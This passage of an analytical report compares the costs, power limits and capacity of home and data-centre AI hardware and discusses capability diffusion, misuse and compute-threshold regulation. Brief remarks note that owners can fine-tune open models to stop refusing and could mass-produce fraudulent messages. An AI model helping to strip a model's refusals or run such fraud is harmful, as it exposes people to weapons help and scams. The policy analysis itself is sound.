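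The companies' links can be fast enough to combine corrections at every step. At 100 terabits per second, sending 2 TB would take 0.16 seconds. Distance adds a delay that extra fibre cannot remove, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through glass. This delay hardly matters for one exchange every few seconds, but it would be a serious problem if a single layer of the model were split between two cities, because the accelerators would have to wait for each other at every layer. Companies therefore keep each copy of the model within one site and send only the combined corrections over the long-distance links.

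## Whether power, price or memory supply stops the owner first

Electricity for a home AI machine costs little compared with the hardware. A machine that draws 1.4 kW, about the most a 15 A American circuit can supply continuously, uses roughly 12,300 kWh a year. That costs about $2,280 at the average US household rate of 18.56 cents per kWh, a government figure for March 2026 reported in Starry Hope's *Your Mini PC Costs $10 to $100 a Year to Run 24/7* (2026). The same electricity would cost $5,180 in Hawaii and $1,470 in North Dakota.

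Most European households pay more. The Brussels Times' *Stark gaps in EU household energy costs as taxes take bigger slice* gives an EU average of €28.96 per 100 kWh for the second half of 2025, or about €3,550 a year for the same machine. National prices ranged from €10.82 in Hungary to €40.42 in Ireland (EU Reporter, *Electricity interconnectivity*, 2026), so the yearly bill could be from €1,330 to €4,960.

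The hardware costs far more. O'Beirne paid about $46,000 for four RTX PRO 6000 cards and $5,687 for the rest of the machine, according to *local-llm*. In August 2026, TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000* reported that NVIDIA had since raised the price to $16,000 per card. The same four would now cost $64,000. HP's version of the DGX Station starts at $132,000, according to TechRadar's *A new $132,000 desktop workstation crams 748GB of memory and liquid cooling*. TechRadar also lists a mini PC with 192 GB of memory at $6,800. The DGX Spark with 128 GB costs $6,995, according to Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*.

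The table assumes that each machine runs at the listed power all year at the average US rate.

| Machine | Price | Wall draw | Electricity per year | Years of electricity the price would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 GB mini PC | $6,800 | 198 W | $320 | 21 |
| Eight DGX Sparks | $56,000 | 950 W | $1,540 | 36 |
| O'Beirne's machine at current card prices, 350 W per card | $69,700 | 1,790 W | $2,910 | 24 |
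| HP's DGX Station | $132,000 | 1,725 W | $2,810 | 47 |

Another DGX Station is on sale for almost $91,100. The difference between that price and HP's would pay for more than 14 years of electricity. Air conditioning could add up to a third to the electricity bill, but the total would still be far below the price of the hardware.

Power can still determine which hardware is the better buy. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s 96GB RTX PRO 6000 Matches Four RTX 5090s* describes a test of a 230-billion-parameter model in which one professional RTX PRO 6000 produced 119 tokens per second and four consumer RTX 5090s produced 121. The professional card cost $9,500 at the time, and the four consumer cards cost $14,000. By August 2026 each option cost about $16,000, but the four cards can draw up to 2,300 W, too much for a 15 A circuit. Mujtaba's claim that the single card uses a quarter of the power is less certain,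 because it compares maximum ratings and the four cards may have run one at a time.

### The memory shortage

Memory prices explain much of the recent rise in hardware prices. AI servers now take most of the world's output of DRAM, the working memory in computers and accelerators. The largest makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have moved production towards the stacked memory in data-centre accelerators, which leaves less for PCs and phones (Herbst, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, 2026). In February, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90 to 95 percent in one quarter (*Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*, 2026). Herbst reports that the price of one common 2 GB chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

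At those prices, the cost of the 64 chips needed for 128 GB rose from about $560 to $3,070. That increase of roughly $2,500 is close to the $3,000 NVIDIA has added to the DGX Spark's price since launch. The comparison is only approximate because the Spark uses a different type of DRAM, with its own prices.

Memory prices explain less of the RTX PRO 6000's price increase. The same calculation for its 96 GB gives an increase of about $1,900, but the card has gone from $7,600 to $16,000. TechSpot attributes the rise to the memory shortage. Unless graphics memory prices have risen much faster than ordinary DRAM prices, most of the extra $8,400 must have another cause, probably strong demand for the card.

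The shortage has also changed what manufacturers sell. In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced a DGX Spark with only 64 GB of memory, which Dell sells for $4,999, a thousand dollars more than the 128 GB model cost at launch. Owners can link the smaller machines, but reaching 1 TB would take sixteen of them and cost about $80,000, compared with $56,000 for eight of the larger ones, so the smaller version suits people with small models. O'Beirne avoided some of the price increase by buying second-hand server parts that use an older type of memory, which saved an estimated $10,000.

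Small buyers also have trouble getting memory. The chief executive of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group said in November that its suppliers were not delivering enough even under contract. The company had to buy the rest on the open market at 30 to 50 percent above contract prices. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that Samsung is putting 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. Micron has already committed most of its 2027 supply, according to Swain (2026) in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*. The biggest cloud companies can afford to compete for what is left. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips will take 68 percent of their capital spending in 2027, up from 47 percent in 2026.

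Forecasts for the end of the shortage differ by several years. Samsung and Micron expect it to last through 2028, and SK Hynix until 2030. Team Group expects the worst period to end in mid-2027 but doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*.

EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that DRAM prices will rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, then more slowly, with increases of 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two quarters of 2027. Compounded, the forecast quarterly increases would make DRAM 19 to 51 percent more expensive at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. A week later, TrendForce said that prices might stop rising in the second half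 of 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). TrendForce expects prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2028 if growth in server shipments slows (すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026)).

Memory makers have a reason to predict a long shortage, since customers who believe them will sign long contracts at high prices. TrendForce doesn't sell memory, and its date for the fall in prices fits the view of Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. But if prices start falling in 2028, they could still take a long time to return to their 2025 level. Storage should get cheaper sooner. 金融界 reports that TrendForce expects an oversupply of flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, with prices falling from the second quarter of 2027, which would help people who stream models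 from a drive.

### Four owners and their limits

The next table checks memory, power, heat and price for four owners. The budgets are examples, and the costs of air conditioning and machine-room work are rough estimates. The German homeowner pays €38.69 per 100 kWh. The university pays €18.37, the EU average for medium-sized business users reported in Cyprus Mail's *cyprus businesses pay second highest electricity rates in europe* (2026).

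| | Renter, US | Homeowner, Germany | Ten-person firm, US office | University group, EU machine room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware budget | $10,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 | $700,000 |
| Largest machine possible | one 192 GB mini PC | four RTX PRO 6000 cards at 350 W | one DGX Station | one DGX B300 |
| Largest 4-bit model in fast memory | about 300 billion parameters | about 600 billion | about 400 billion | 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) |
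| Wall draw | 0.2 kW | 1.8 kW | 1.7 kW | 15.1 kW |
| Wiring | fits a 15 A circuit | fits an ordinary outlet | needs a 20 A circuit | exceeds 10 kW per rack |
| Heat | warms a closed room by 3 °C | would warm it by 24 °C | needs cooling at night too | exceeds the rack's cooling |
| Electricity per year | $320 | €6,070 | $2,810 | €24,300 |
| First limit | price | heat | wiring | power and cooling per rack |
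| Cost of lifting it | $10,400 | about €2,000 | about $500 | tens of thousands of euros |

The renter runs out of money long before running out of power. Three of the mini PCs could hold the 375 GB version of Kimi K2.5 that AMD ran on its cluster. They would cost $20,400, which is $10,400 over budget, and draw about 600 W. The bedroom circuit could power seven of them, which would cost $47,600. Wiring could stop a much richer renter who wanted a DGX Station, because it needs a 20 A circuit and the landlord may refuse to install one.

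The German homeowner can plug in four large cards without an electrician, but their heat would make a closed room unbearable within hours. A split air conditioner would solve this for about 3 percent of the machine's price. Price is again the next limit, because eight cards alone would cost $128,000.

The firm's first problem, that its office has only 15 A outlets, is even cheaper to fix. A new circuit near the electrical panel costs less than half a percent of HP's price for the computer. The firm should also check whether the building turns off its air conditioning at night and on weekends, when the machine may be running its longest jobs.

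Power and cooling are a more serious problem for the university. Its older machine room supplies 10 kW per rack, and the DGX B300 draws about 15 kW. The group could pay for a new feed and extra cooling, or stay under the limit with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, which draw about 5.7 kW. A DGX B300 typically costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the new feed and cooling would probably add no more than a tenth to the total. Delaying the purchase could cost more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that servers with NVIDIA's AI chips will cost over 15 percent more from early 2027. That would add at least $75,000 to the price of a $500,000 server, enough to pay for more than two years of its electricity.

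Power or cooling is thus the first obstacle for three of the four, but removing it costs them a small fraction of what they spend on hardware. Power and cooling mainly prevent ownership for well-funded renters and for organisations that want a whole rack. Price stops most other people first.

### Owning compared with renting by the hour

A cloud customer can rent the same kinds of accelerators and pay only for the hours they run. An owner pays for the hardware whether it runs or not:

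*owner's cost per hour = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ hours of use + kilowatts × price per kWh*

The table assumes that each machine lasts four years, has no resale value, runs on electricity at the average US rate and is switched off when not in use.

| Daily use | Eight DGX Sparks | O'Beirne's machine at current prices | HP's DGX Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $19.30 per hour | $24.20 | $45.50 |
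| 8 hours | $5.00 | $6.30 | $11.60 |
| 24 hours | $1.80 | $2.30 | $4.10 |

Used eight hours a day, each of O'Beirne's four cards costs about $1.57 per hour. If a cloud company charged $1.50 per hour for the same card, owning would be cheaper only for someone who used the machine more than 8.4 hours a day. The threshold would be 13 hours at a rental price of $1 and about 6 hours at $2. Few individuals use a machine that much unless they run agents overnight.

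Renting has inconveniences that aren't included in the hourly price. The customer has to load the model at the start of each session or pay to store it between sessions. Copying a 350 GB model takes about five minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and much longer over a slower connection. The accelerator may be unavailable during a shortage.

### Owning compared with buying tokens

Many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. O'Beirne's machine generates about 80 tokens per second for one user. If it ran nonstop for eight hours a day, it would generate 841 million tokens in a year, and the hardware and electricity would cost about $18,400. A host that charged $3 per million output tokens would supply the same amount for about $2,500.

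Running the machine day and night lowers the owner's cost to about $8 per million tokens, still well above $3. Batching across many customers explains much of the difference. To match $3, O'Beirne's machine would have to average about 215 tokens per second all year, which would take several agents working in parallel.

Electricity matters more when compared with a host's price than with the purchase price. Power for O'Beirne's machine costs $1.15 per million tokens at the average US rate and would cost €2.40 in Germany. Even if the machine were free, someone in Germany would save very little by running it instead of paying a host $3 per million tokens.

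Ownership looks better for work that involves a lot of reading, because hosts also charge for the tokens a model reads, usually at a lower rate. A coding agent might read 20 tokens for each one it writes. At 60 cents per million tokens read, that would add $12 to the cost of each million tokens written, bringing it to $15. O'Beirne's machine could then be cheaper if it ran all day, though reading takes time and would reduce its output. But much of what an agent reads is text it has already sent, and hosts that give a large discount for repeated text would regain most of their advantage.

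ServeTheHome believes that its own machines save a lot of money. Its staff generate more than 10 million tokens a day with several large models. At $3 per million, those tokens would cost about $11,000 a year. If the site's eight GB10 machines did all of this work, they would cost about $9,500 a year, including electricity, at the DGX Spark's launch price, or $15,500 at the October 2026 price. ServeTheHome may therefore be saving money, but someone who buys the same cluster today may not.

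### Why people own these machines anyway

Privacy is the most common reason to own the hardware. ServeTheHome expects the DGX Station to sell well to groups of developers who want to keep their data on site. O'Beirne is comfortable using speech recognition on a local machine but not a hosted service, which would send recordings of everything said to another company. A contract can forbid a host from storing or reading customers' data, but the customer has to trust the host to comply.

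Some owners also want independence from providers, who can withdraw a model, raise its price, refuse certain requests or close an account. Owners can alter a model they have downloaded and keep using it for as long as their hardware works. *local-llm* appeals directly to readers who are uneasy about the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. O'Beirne keeps copies of every model on two 8 TB drives, which cost $1,200 together.

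Someone who worries that a model will disappear doesn't need a $64,000 set of cards. They can download the model now, store it cheaply on those drives and rent accelerators if the hosts ever drop it. This would be less private than running it at home, and it would fail if cloud companies refused the customer or had no accelerators free. For most people it is still much better value than buying hardware as insurance.

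An owner also bets that the machine will stay useful. In July 2026, O'Beirne's 384 GB was enough only for a pruned version of GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 needs four times as much memory. A customer who buys tokens can switch to the larger model the same day, while an owner has to buy more cards or accept an older or heavily compressed model.

Resale value could greatly change the net cost of owning a card. Anyone who ordered an RTX PRO 6000 for $7,600 in early 2025 could have used it for over a year and then sold it at a profit. Someone who pays $16,000 now could lose much of it if memory prices fall in 2028, as TrendForce expects.

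## What the limits mean for the spread of capable models

A 15-amp circuit in an American building can supply about 1.4 kW continuously, and that limit won't change unless someone rewires the building. But the models that can run within it keep getting better. If that continues, a power limit only delays the spread of a given ability, and the question is for how long.

### How far a home machine trails the frontier

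In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used the GPQA Diamond test, the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

Two models in the data illustrate this lag. EXAONE 4.0, a small model with 32 billion parameters from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent about seven months earlier, in December 2024. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had raised the top score to 87 percent.

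Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. A likely example in its data is Xiaomi's MiMo, which has under 8 billion parameters. In June 2025 it scored 60.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, matching OpenAI's o1-mini from nine months earlier. But it scored only 58.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, well below the 70 percent that Claude 3 Opus had reached fifteen months earlier. Tuning could explain the difference, but so could size, since a small model can store fewer facts and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects.

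In data ending in August 2025, Epoch AI priced the RTX 5090 at under $2,500. A year later, the card cost about $4,000 and still had 32 GB of memory. So although a fixed power supply can run more capable models each year, doing so may require spending more on hardware.

One gaming card also uses well under half of the circuit's capacity. In 2026, an owner using the full circuit could run much larger models, such as Kimi K2.5 on eight GB10 machines or O'Beirne's pruned GLM-5.2 on four capped cards. The largest open models have grown even faster. The GB10 machines needed for Kimi K3 would slightly exceed the circuit's limit for long jobs, so the models a household can run now trail the largest open models as well as the closed ones.

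Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly tied Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which suggests that the gap is now very small on some work. Its lower rank on Agent Arena suggests a larger gap on the mix of jobs people bring to agents, though neither result gives a lag in months.

### What "Intelligence per Watt" measured

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what local machines can answer. Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI put about a million questions to more than 20 "local" models, which they define as models with at most 20 billion active parameters. About half the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems with known answers. Local models matched or beat a frontier model on 23.2 percent of questions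 in 2023 and 71.3 percent in 2025.

The study's main measure divides accuracy by power:

*intelligence per watt = share of questions answered correctly ÷ average power in watts*

In *Intelligence per Watt*, the accuracy of local models per watt of power rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7, so more than half of the progress came from models that owners could download for free. Owners still needed enough memory to run them. At 4 bits, the 2023 model Mixtral 8x7B fits in 24 GB, while gpt-oss-120b, the best single local model in the study, takes up at least 60 GB.

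The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. A rise from 23.2 to 71.3 percent is a threefold improvement, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that, over the same period, relative improvements were only 32.2 percent on chat and 50.1 percent on reasoning. The figures would be consistent if those for chat and reasoning were percentage points, since the overall rise is 48 points.

The study's headline result is higher still, with local models answering 88.7 percent of the questions. This counts a question as answered if any local model got it right, which assumes the user always knows which model to ask. Gpt-oss-120b alone averaged 71.4 percent. On the same measure, the local models scored higher than the cloud models on three of the four question sets, but there were only three cloud models, so the local group had many more chances to include a right answer.

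For the chat questions, another language model judged the answers and counted a tie as a success. It compared them with answers from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, so on half the questions "frontier" meant the best open model of August 2025. Nearly all the results are for single questions with single replies. An agent that works for an hour has to get many steps right in a row, so a model that handles 71 percent of single questions could fail at most such jobs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did report the same general pattern in a smaller test on two agent benchmarks.

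Data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running the same models. The power figures cover only the accelerator, and each chip handled one question at a time. Serving one user leaves much of a data-centre chip's capacity unused, so the true gap is larger.

Intelligence per watt is also a poor guide to danger. Qwen3-4B answered 49.6 percent of the questions correctly. On a chip that drew half the power, it would score higher than gpt-oss-120b on this ratio despite failing an additional fifth of the questions. The questions that matter most for misuse are probably among the hard ones.

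### The access effect and the performance effect

Progress of this kind doesn't necessarily bring small owners closer to large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher level with the resources they already have, so the largest owners reach new abilities first.

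If better methods halve the computing needed to train a given model, a developer with 50 racks can train a model that used to take 100. This is the access effect. But a developer with 100 racks can train a model that used to take 200, which developers with 50 racks cannot yet do.

Both effects are visible in training today. The exabox could repeat the training of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which once required an AI company's cluster, but it is too slow to catch up with Moonshot's newer models.

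An open-weight release spreads capabilities much faster than cheaper training does. Pilz, Heim and Brown wrote about who can train a model, but once a developer publishes the weights, others need only enough hardware to run them. How long others wait for a capability then depends more on the developer's decision to publish than on the cost of computing.

The performance effect also applies to running models. InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, includes a test called AgentX that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. SemiAnalysis found that on Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, NVIDIA's older H100 processed 6,053 tokens per second per chip while each user received 71 tokens per second. Each chip in the newer GB300 rack processed 108,434 while each user received 233, which is 18 times the work per chip at more than three times the speed for each user.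 Part of the gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100's circuits don't support.

Other comparisons give different multiples. SemiAnalysis reports a difference of up to 55 times between the H100 and the GB200 rack at 75 tokens per second per user. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* cites InferenceX for a gain of up to 25 times per watt on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both figures are best cases, and the multiple depends heavily on the speed at which the chips are compared, because an older chip does very little total work when pushed close to its top speed. Even a tenfold gain would go first to companies that can house a 140 kW rack.

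The performance effect matters less for tasks where improvement beyond a certain level has no use. Once a small model translates a letter as well as anyone needs, a larger one adds nothing. When two sides compete, such as to find a software flaw first, there may be no such level, and the better model keeps its advantage.

### One agent or thousands

Two owners of the same model can do very different amounts with it. A household might run a handful of agents on separate tasks, while a data centre runs thousands.

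InferenceX tested Qwen 3.5 on both kinds of hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* compares the GB300 rack with the RTX PRO 6000, using requests of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000. It gives costs, and the speeds follow from them:

*tokens per second per chip = cost per chip-hour ÷ cost per token ÷ 3,600*

When each user receives 56 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.017 on the rack and $0.194 on the workstation card. At $2.31 per chip-hour for the rack and $0.68 for the card, these costs imply that each rack chip processes about 38,000 tokens per second and each card about 970. About a ninth of these tokens are output, and the rest are input.

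According to SemiAnalysis, a rack chip needs 2.12 kW, including its share of the processors, networking and cooling. NVIDIA rates the workstation card at 600 W, but a four-card machine draws about 770 W per card at the wall. At those power levels, the rack processes about 17,900 tokens per second per kilowatt, roughly 14 times the workstation's figure of about 1,260.

That comparison may overstate the rack's advantage. In many large installations, some chips process prompts while others generate replies, and SemiAnalysis warns that its costs for these installations may count only one of the two groups. The number of users provides a check. The rack served about 2,983 simultaneous sessions at 56 tokens per second each, or 167,000 new tokens per second. If all 72 chips shared that work, the rack processed about 9,900 tokens per second per kilowatt, eight times the workstation's figure.

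The power figures are also ratings, and SemiAnalysis' *Thermal design power* explains that InferenceX does not yet measure how much power the chips draw during a test. An owner can narrow the efficiency gap between the workstation and the rack by capping the workstation's cards at 300 W, which would raise its output to nearly 1,800 tokens per second per kilowatt. The rack would still be several times more efficient, mainly because it serves thousands of conversations each time it reads the model's parameters, while the workstation handled about ten.

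The costs and speeds imply that about four cards served those ten sessions. The table uses that figure and assumes that each group of 2,983 sessions needs a whole rack. It also assumes that a 260 W cap slows the cards by slightly more than a quarter, extrapolated from the 300 W test.

| Installation | Power | Agents at once | Tokens per second for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 15 A household circuit, four cards capped at 260 W | 1.4 kW | about 10 | about 40 |
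| One 240 V circuit, four cards at 600 W | 3.1 kW | about 10 | 56 |
| GB300 rack, including its share of cooling | 153 kW | about 3,000 | 56 |
| One-megawatt site, six racks | 0.92 MW | about 18,000 | 56 |
| One gigawatt of the same racks | 1 GW | almost 20 million | 56 |

A one-megawatt site thus runs about 1,800 times as many agents as a household circuit, although it has only about 700 times the power.

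Real coding agents would lower all these numbers because they process much longer inputs. The median input in the AgentX test is 140,000 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), though the software can reuse nearly all of it from one step to the next. On this test, GB300s handled about 601 sessions at 233 tokens per second per user. If those sessions filled one rack, a one-megawatt site could run 3,600 such agents, each writing four times as fast as in the table. NVIDIA's B300 handled about 44 sessions at 103 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis reports. If those ran on one eight-chip server, a company could run 44 coding agents at that speed on 15 kW.

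SemiAnalysis has no AgentX result for the RTX PRO 6000, so the household figure for long jobs is a guess. Memory would be one difficulty, because with Kimi K2.5 an agent with 140,000 tokens of context needs nearly 10 GB for its key-value cache, and ten such agents would need 98 GB.

Large owners can also handle fewer requests at once to make each one faster. In one InferenceX test, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the total output per chip from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. TileRT, a program that Xiaomi and the Chinese developer Z.ai use to serve customers who pay for fast replies, is an extreme case. It runs a 744-billion-parameter model at up to about 500 tokens per second on one eight-chip server, but each server handles only one request at a time. A data centre can use this for its few most urgent jobs and run everything else in large batches.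 A household can't reach that speed by turning off its other agents, because its hardware's memory is too slow. With two users instead of ten, Qwen 3.5 reached 121 tokens per second on the workstation cards.

Software improvements also speed up hardware an owner already has. *Real-World Performance on 4x RTX PRO 6000 (SM120)* reports an earlier user's test that reached only 50.5 tokens per second for one user, on a model of the same size. The fast 4-bit path did not work on these cards at the time, so the owner used a slower fallback. SemiAnalysis later served two users at more than twice that speed. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but a gain from software requires no extra wiring or cooling.

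### Whether wide ownership guards against concentrated power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Someone who owns both the weights and a machine that can run them doesn't need anyone's permission to use the model. If only a few companies could run capable models, they could decide who may use them and for what, and a government could pressure them to cut people off.

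Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) make a technical version of the case in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*. They accept that training belongs in large central facilities but propose shipping finished models like software, to run on personal and office machines. A supplier's outage would then no longer stop anyone's work, and confidential questions would stay in the building. They also expect large energy savings, which the measurements do not support. InferenceX and *Intelligence per Watt* both found data-centre chips more efficient than local ones on the same model.

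Within a household's electrical limits, a home machine can protect its owner's access to capable models and run ten agents, which is plenty for one person's work. But a household can't counterbalance an AI company's power if that power comes from running millions of agents. About two million households would each need a four-card machine to match one gigawatt of GB300 racks. The machines would cost around $140 billion at current prices, and home internet connections would still be too slow to link them for training a frontier model.

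Mid-sized owners are a more realistic counterweight. A university, newspaper group or small country could afford a megawatt, which would run thousands of agents, enough to audit a government's accounts or check a company's claims about its model. But these owners would still depend on others to train the models. If an AI company stopped publishing weights, they could keep using the ageing models they already had but might not get newer ones.

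### Whether dangerous abilities spread before defences

The opposing concern is that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers will reach private hands before anyone has prepared. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it is widely available an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that governments should use this time to build defences, because they can't stop the spread for good. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, the buffer is 6 to 12 months for the abilities of models that fit on a gaming card. Software companies can fix a flaw in that time, but hospitals often take longer to install the fix, and new vaccines or screening rules for DNA orders can take years.

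Power limits add little to the buffer when a single copy is enough to cause harm. Someone who wants step-by-step help with a weapon needs only one conversation, and it may not matter if the answer takes all night. Any machine that can hold the model is enough. The owner can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

Large-scale harm doesn't always need many agents. Four power-capped cards on a household circuit could generate about 27 million tokens a day, enough for more than 100,000 fraudulent messages of 200 tokens, each drawing on 1,600 tokens of background about its target. The sender's difficulty would be delivering them without getting blocked.

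A limit of ten agents matters for work that takes each agent hours, such as breaking into thousands of different networks. This supports a second argument in Zuckerberg's essay, that institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors with less in check, provided everyone has models of a similar generation. A defender with a megawatt can run about 1,800 times as many agents as an attacker with one household circuit, and may have a newer model. That is a strong advantage in cybersecurity, though an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed or not yet repaired. The advantage is weaker in biology because more agents can't speed up a clinical trial proportionally.

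### What power limits add when anyone can rent

Having access to a model doesn't require owning the hardware that runs it, a distinction sometimes missing from both arguments. Companies host most large open-weight models, often within days of release, and sell their output for a few dollars per million tokens. Someone with an old laptop and a credit card can therefore run a thousand agents without installing any wiring or cooling, and with almost no delay after a model's release.

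Companies that host models can still monitor their customers and turn them away. A user who wants to avoid this can rent accelerators and load a modified model. The cloud company may not see the conversations, but it still knows who is paying and how much computing they use. Only users who run the model on their own machine have no outside company involved.

Power limits therefore make it harder to run many agents secretly. An owner who fills a house with computers can draw about 38 kW continuously from a 200 A service. After allowing for air conditioning, that is enough for nine four-card machines at full power. These would cost over $600,000 and run about 90 agents. Running a thousand agents would take around 300 kW of such machines, or part of a GB300 rack. Either way, the owner would need a new grid connection or space in a data centre, and an electricity company or landlord would know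 about it.

At the lower end of this range, a person can keep and use a capable model without anyone's permission, which offers some comfort to people worried about concentrated power. It also means that power and cooling limits will not stop a patient individual who needs only one copy from misusing it. The best chance to prevent such misuse comes before the developer publishes the weights, when tests can still affect the decision.

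## Rules that depend on the size of a computing installation

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and no government can recall the copies. Several proposals for governing AI therefore apply their rules to accelerators, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for regulating hardware. Large-scale AI computing is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. Hardware is excludable, meaning that a supplier or government can keep someone from getting it, which is much harder with data or a finished model. It is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is concentrated because only a few companies design the chips, make them or build the machines that make them.

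All four hold for a 100 MW site. It needs about 50,000 accelerators of the GB300 generation, a substation and a large cooling plant, and the supplier knows who bought the chips. Span's 12.5 kW XFRA unit, the 16-card machine outside a house, would be hard to recognise from its power use alone. But Span controls every unit and knows its address, so a government could regulate thousands of them by regulating one company.

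A privately owned 1.6 kW DGX Station is harder to govern. Its speed is on the specification sheet and its accelerator comes only from NVIDIA, but several manufacturers and many resellers sell the machine, and they can refuse a buyer only before the sale. From outside the building, its heat looks like an electric heater's. Graphics cards and DGX Sparks are even harder to trace because owners can resell them privately. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips and recommend leaving small-scale computing out of the rules, so they don't claim that their argument extends this far.

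### Training thresholds in kilowatts

The main thresholds in AI law are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, and the three laws have closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every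 year, the first such requirement in the United States (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). Large developers are those with revenue above $500 million a year (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A presidential order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute figure (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

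The strictest thresholds come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²².

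None of these thresholds corresponds to a fixed number of kilowatts, because a small machine can do the same arithmetic as a large one if it runs for longer. The conversion therefore needs an assumed length for the training run:

*power in kilowatts = training operations ÷ (run time in seconds × operations per second per kilowatt)*

NVIDIA's H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A full DGX H100 server has eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 does 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Reaching the EU threshold in that time would take about 2,900 H100s, which would draw 3.7 MW.

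| Training threshold | Rule | Power for a 100-day run on H100 servers | Power for a 100-day run on GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | draft treaty, approval and monitoring | 3.7 kW | 0.9 kW |
| 10²⁴ | draft treaty, ban | 370 kW | 90 kW |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 3.7 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York and Illinois | 37 MW | 9 MW |

The GB300 column assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, as in the earlier training estimates. Together, these assumptions account for a factor of 2.5 in the fourfold difference between the columns, and the newer hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.7.

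The laws in force are unlikely to affect a private owner. A house drawing its full 38 kW around the clock would take more than six years to reach the EU threshold, even with hardware as efficient as a GB300 rack. Someone who only downloads and runs a model hasn't trained it, so the developer's duties don't apply. Fine-tuning seldom changes this in Europe, where the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

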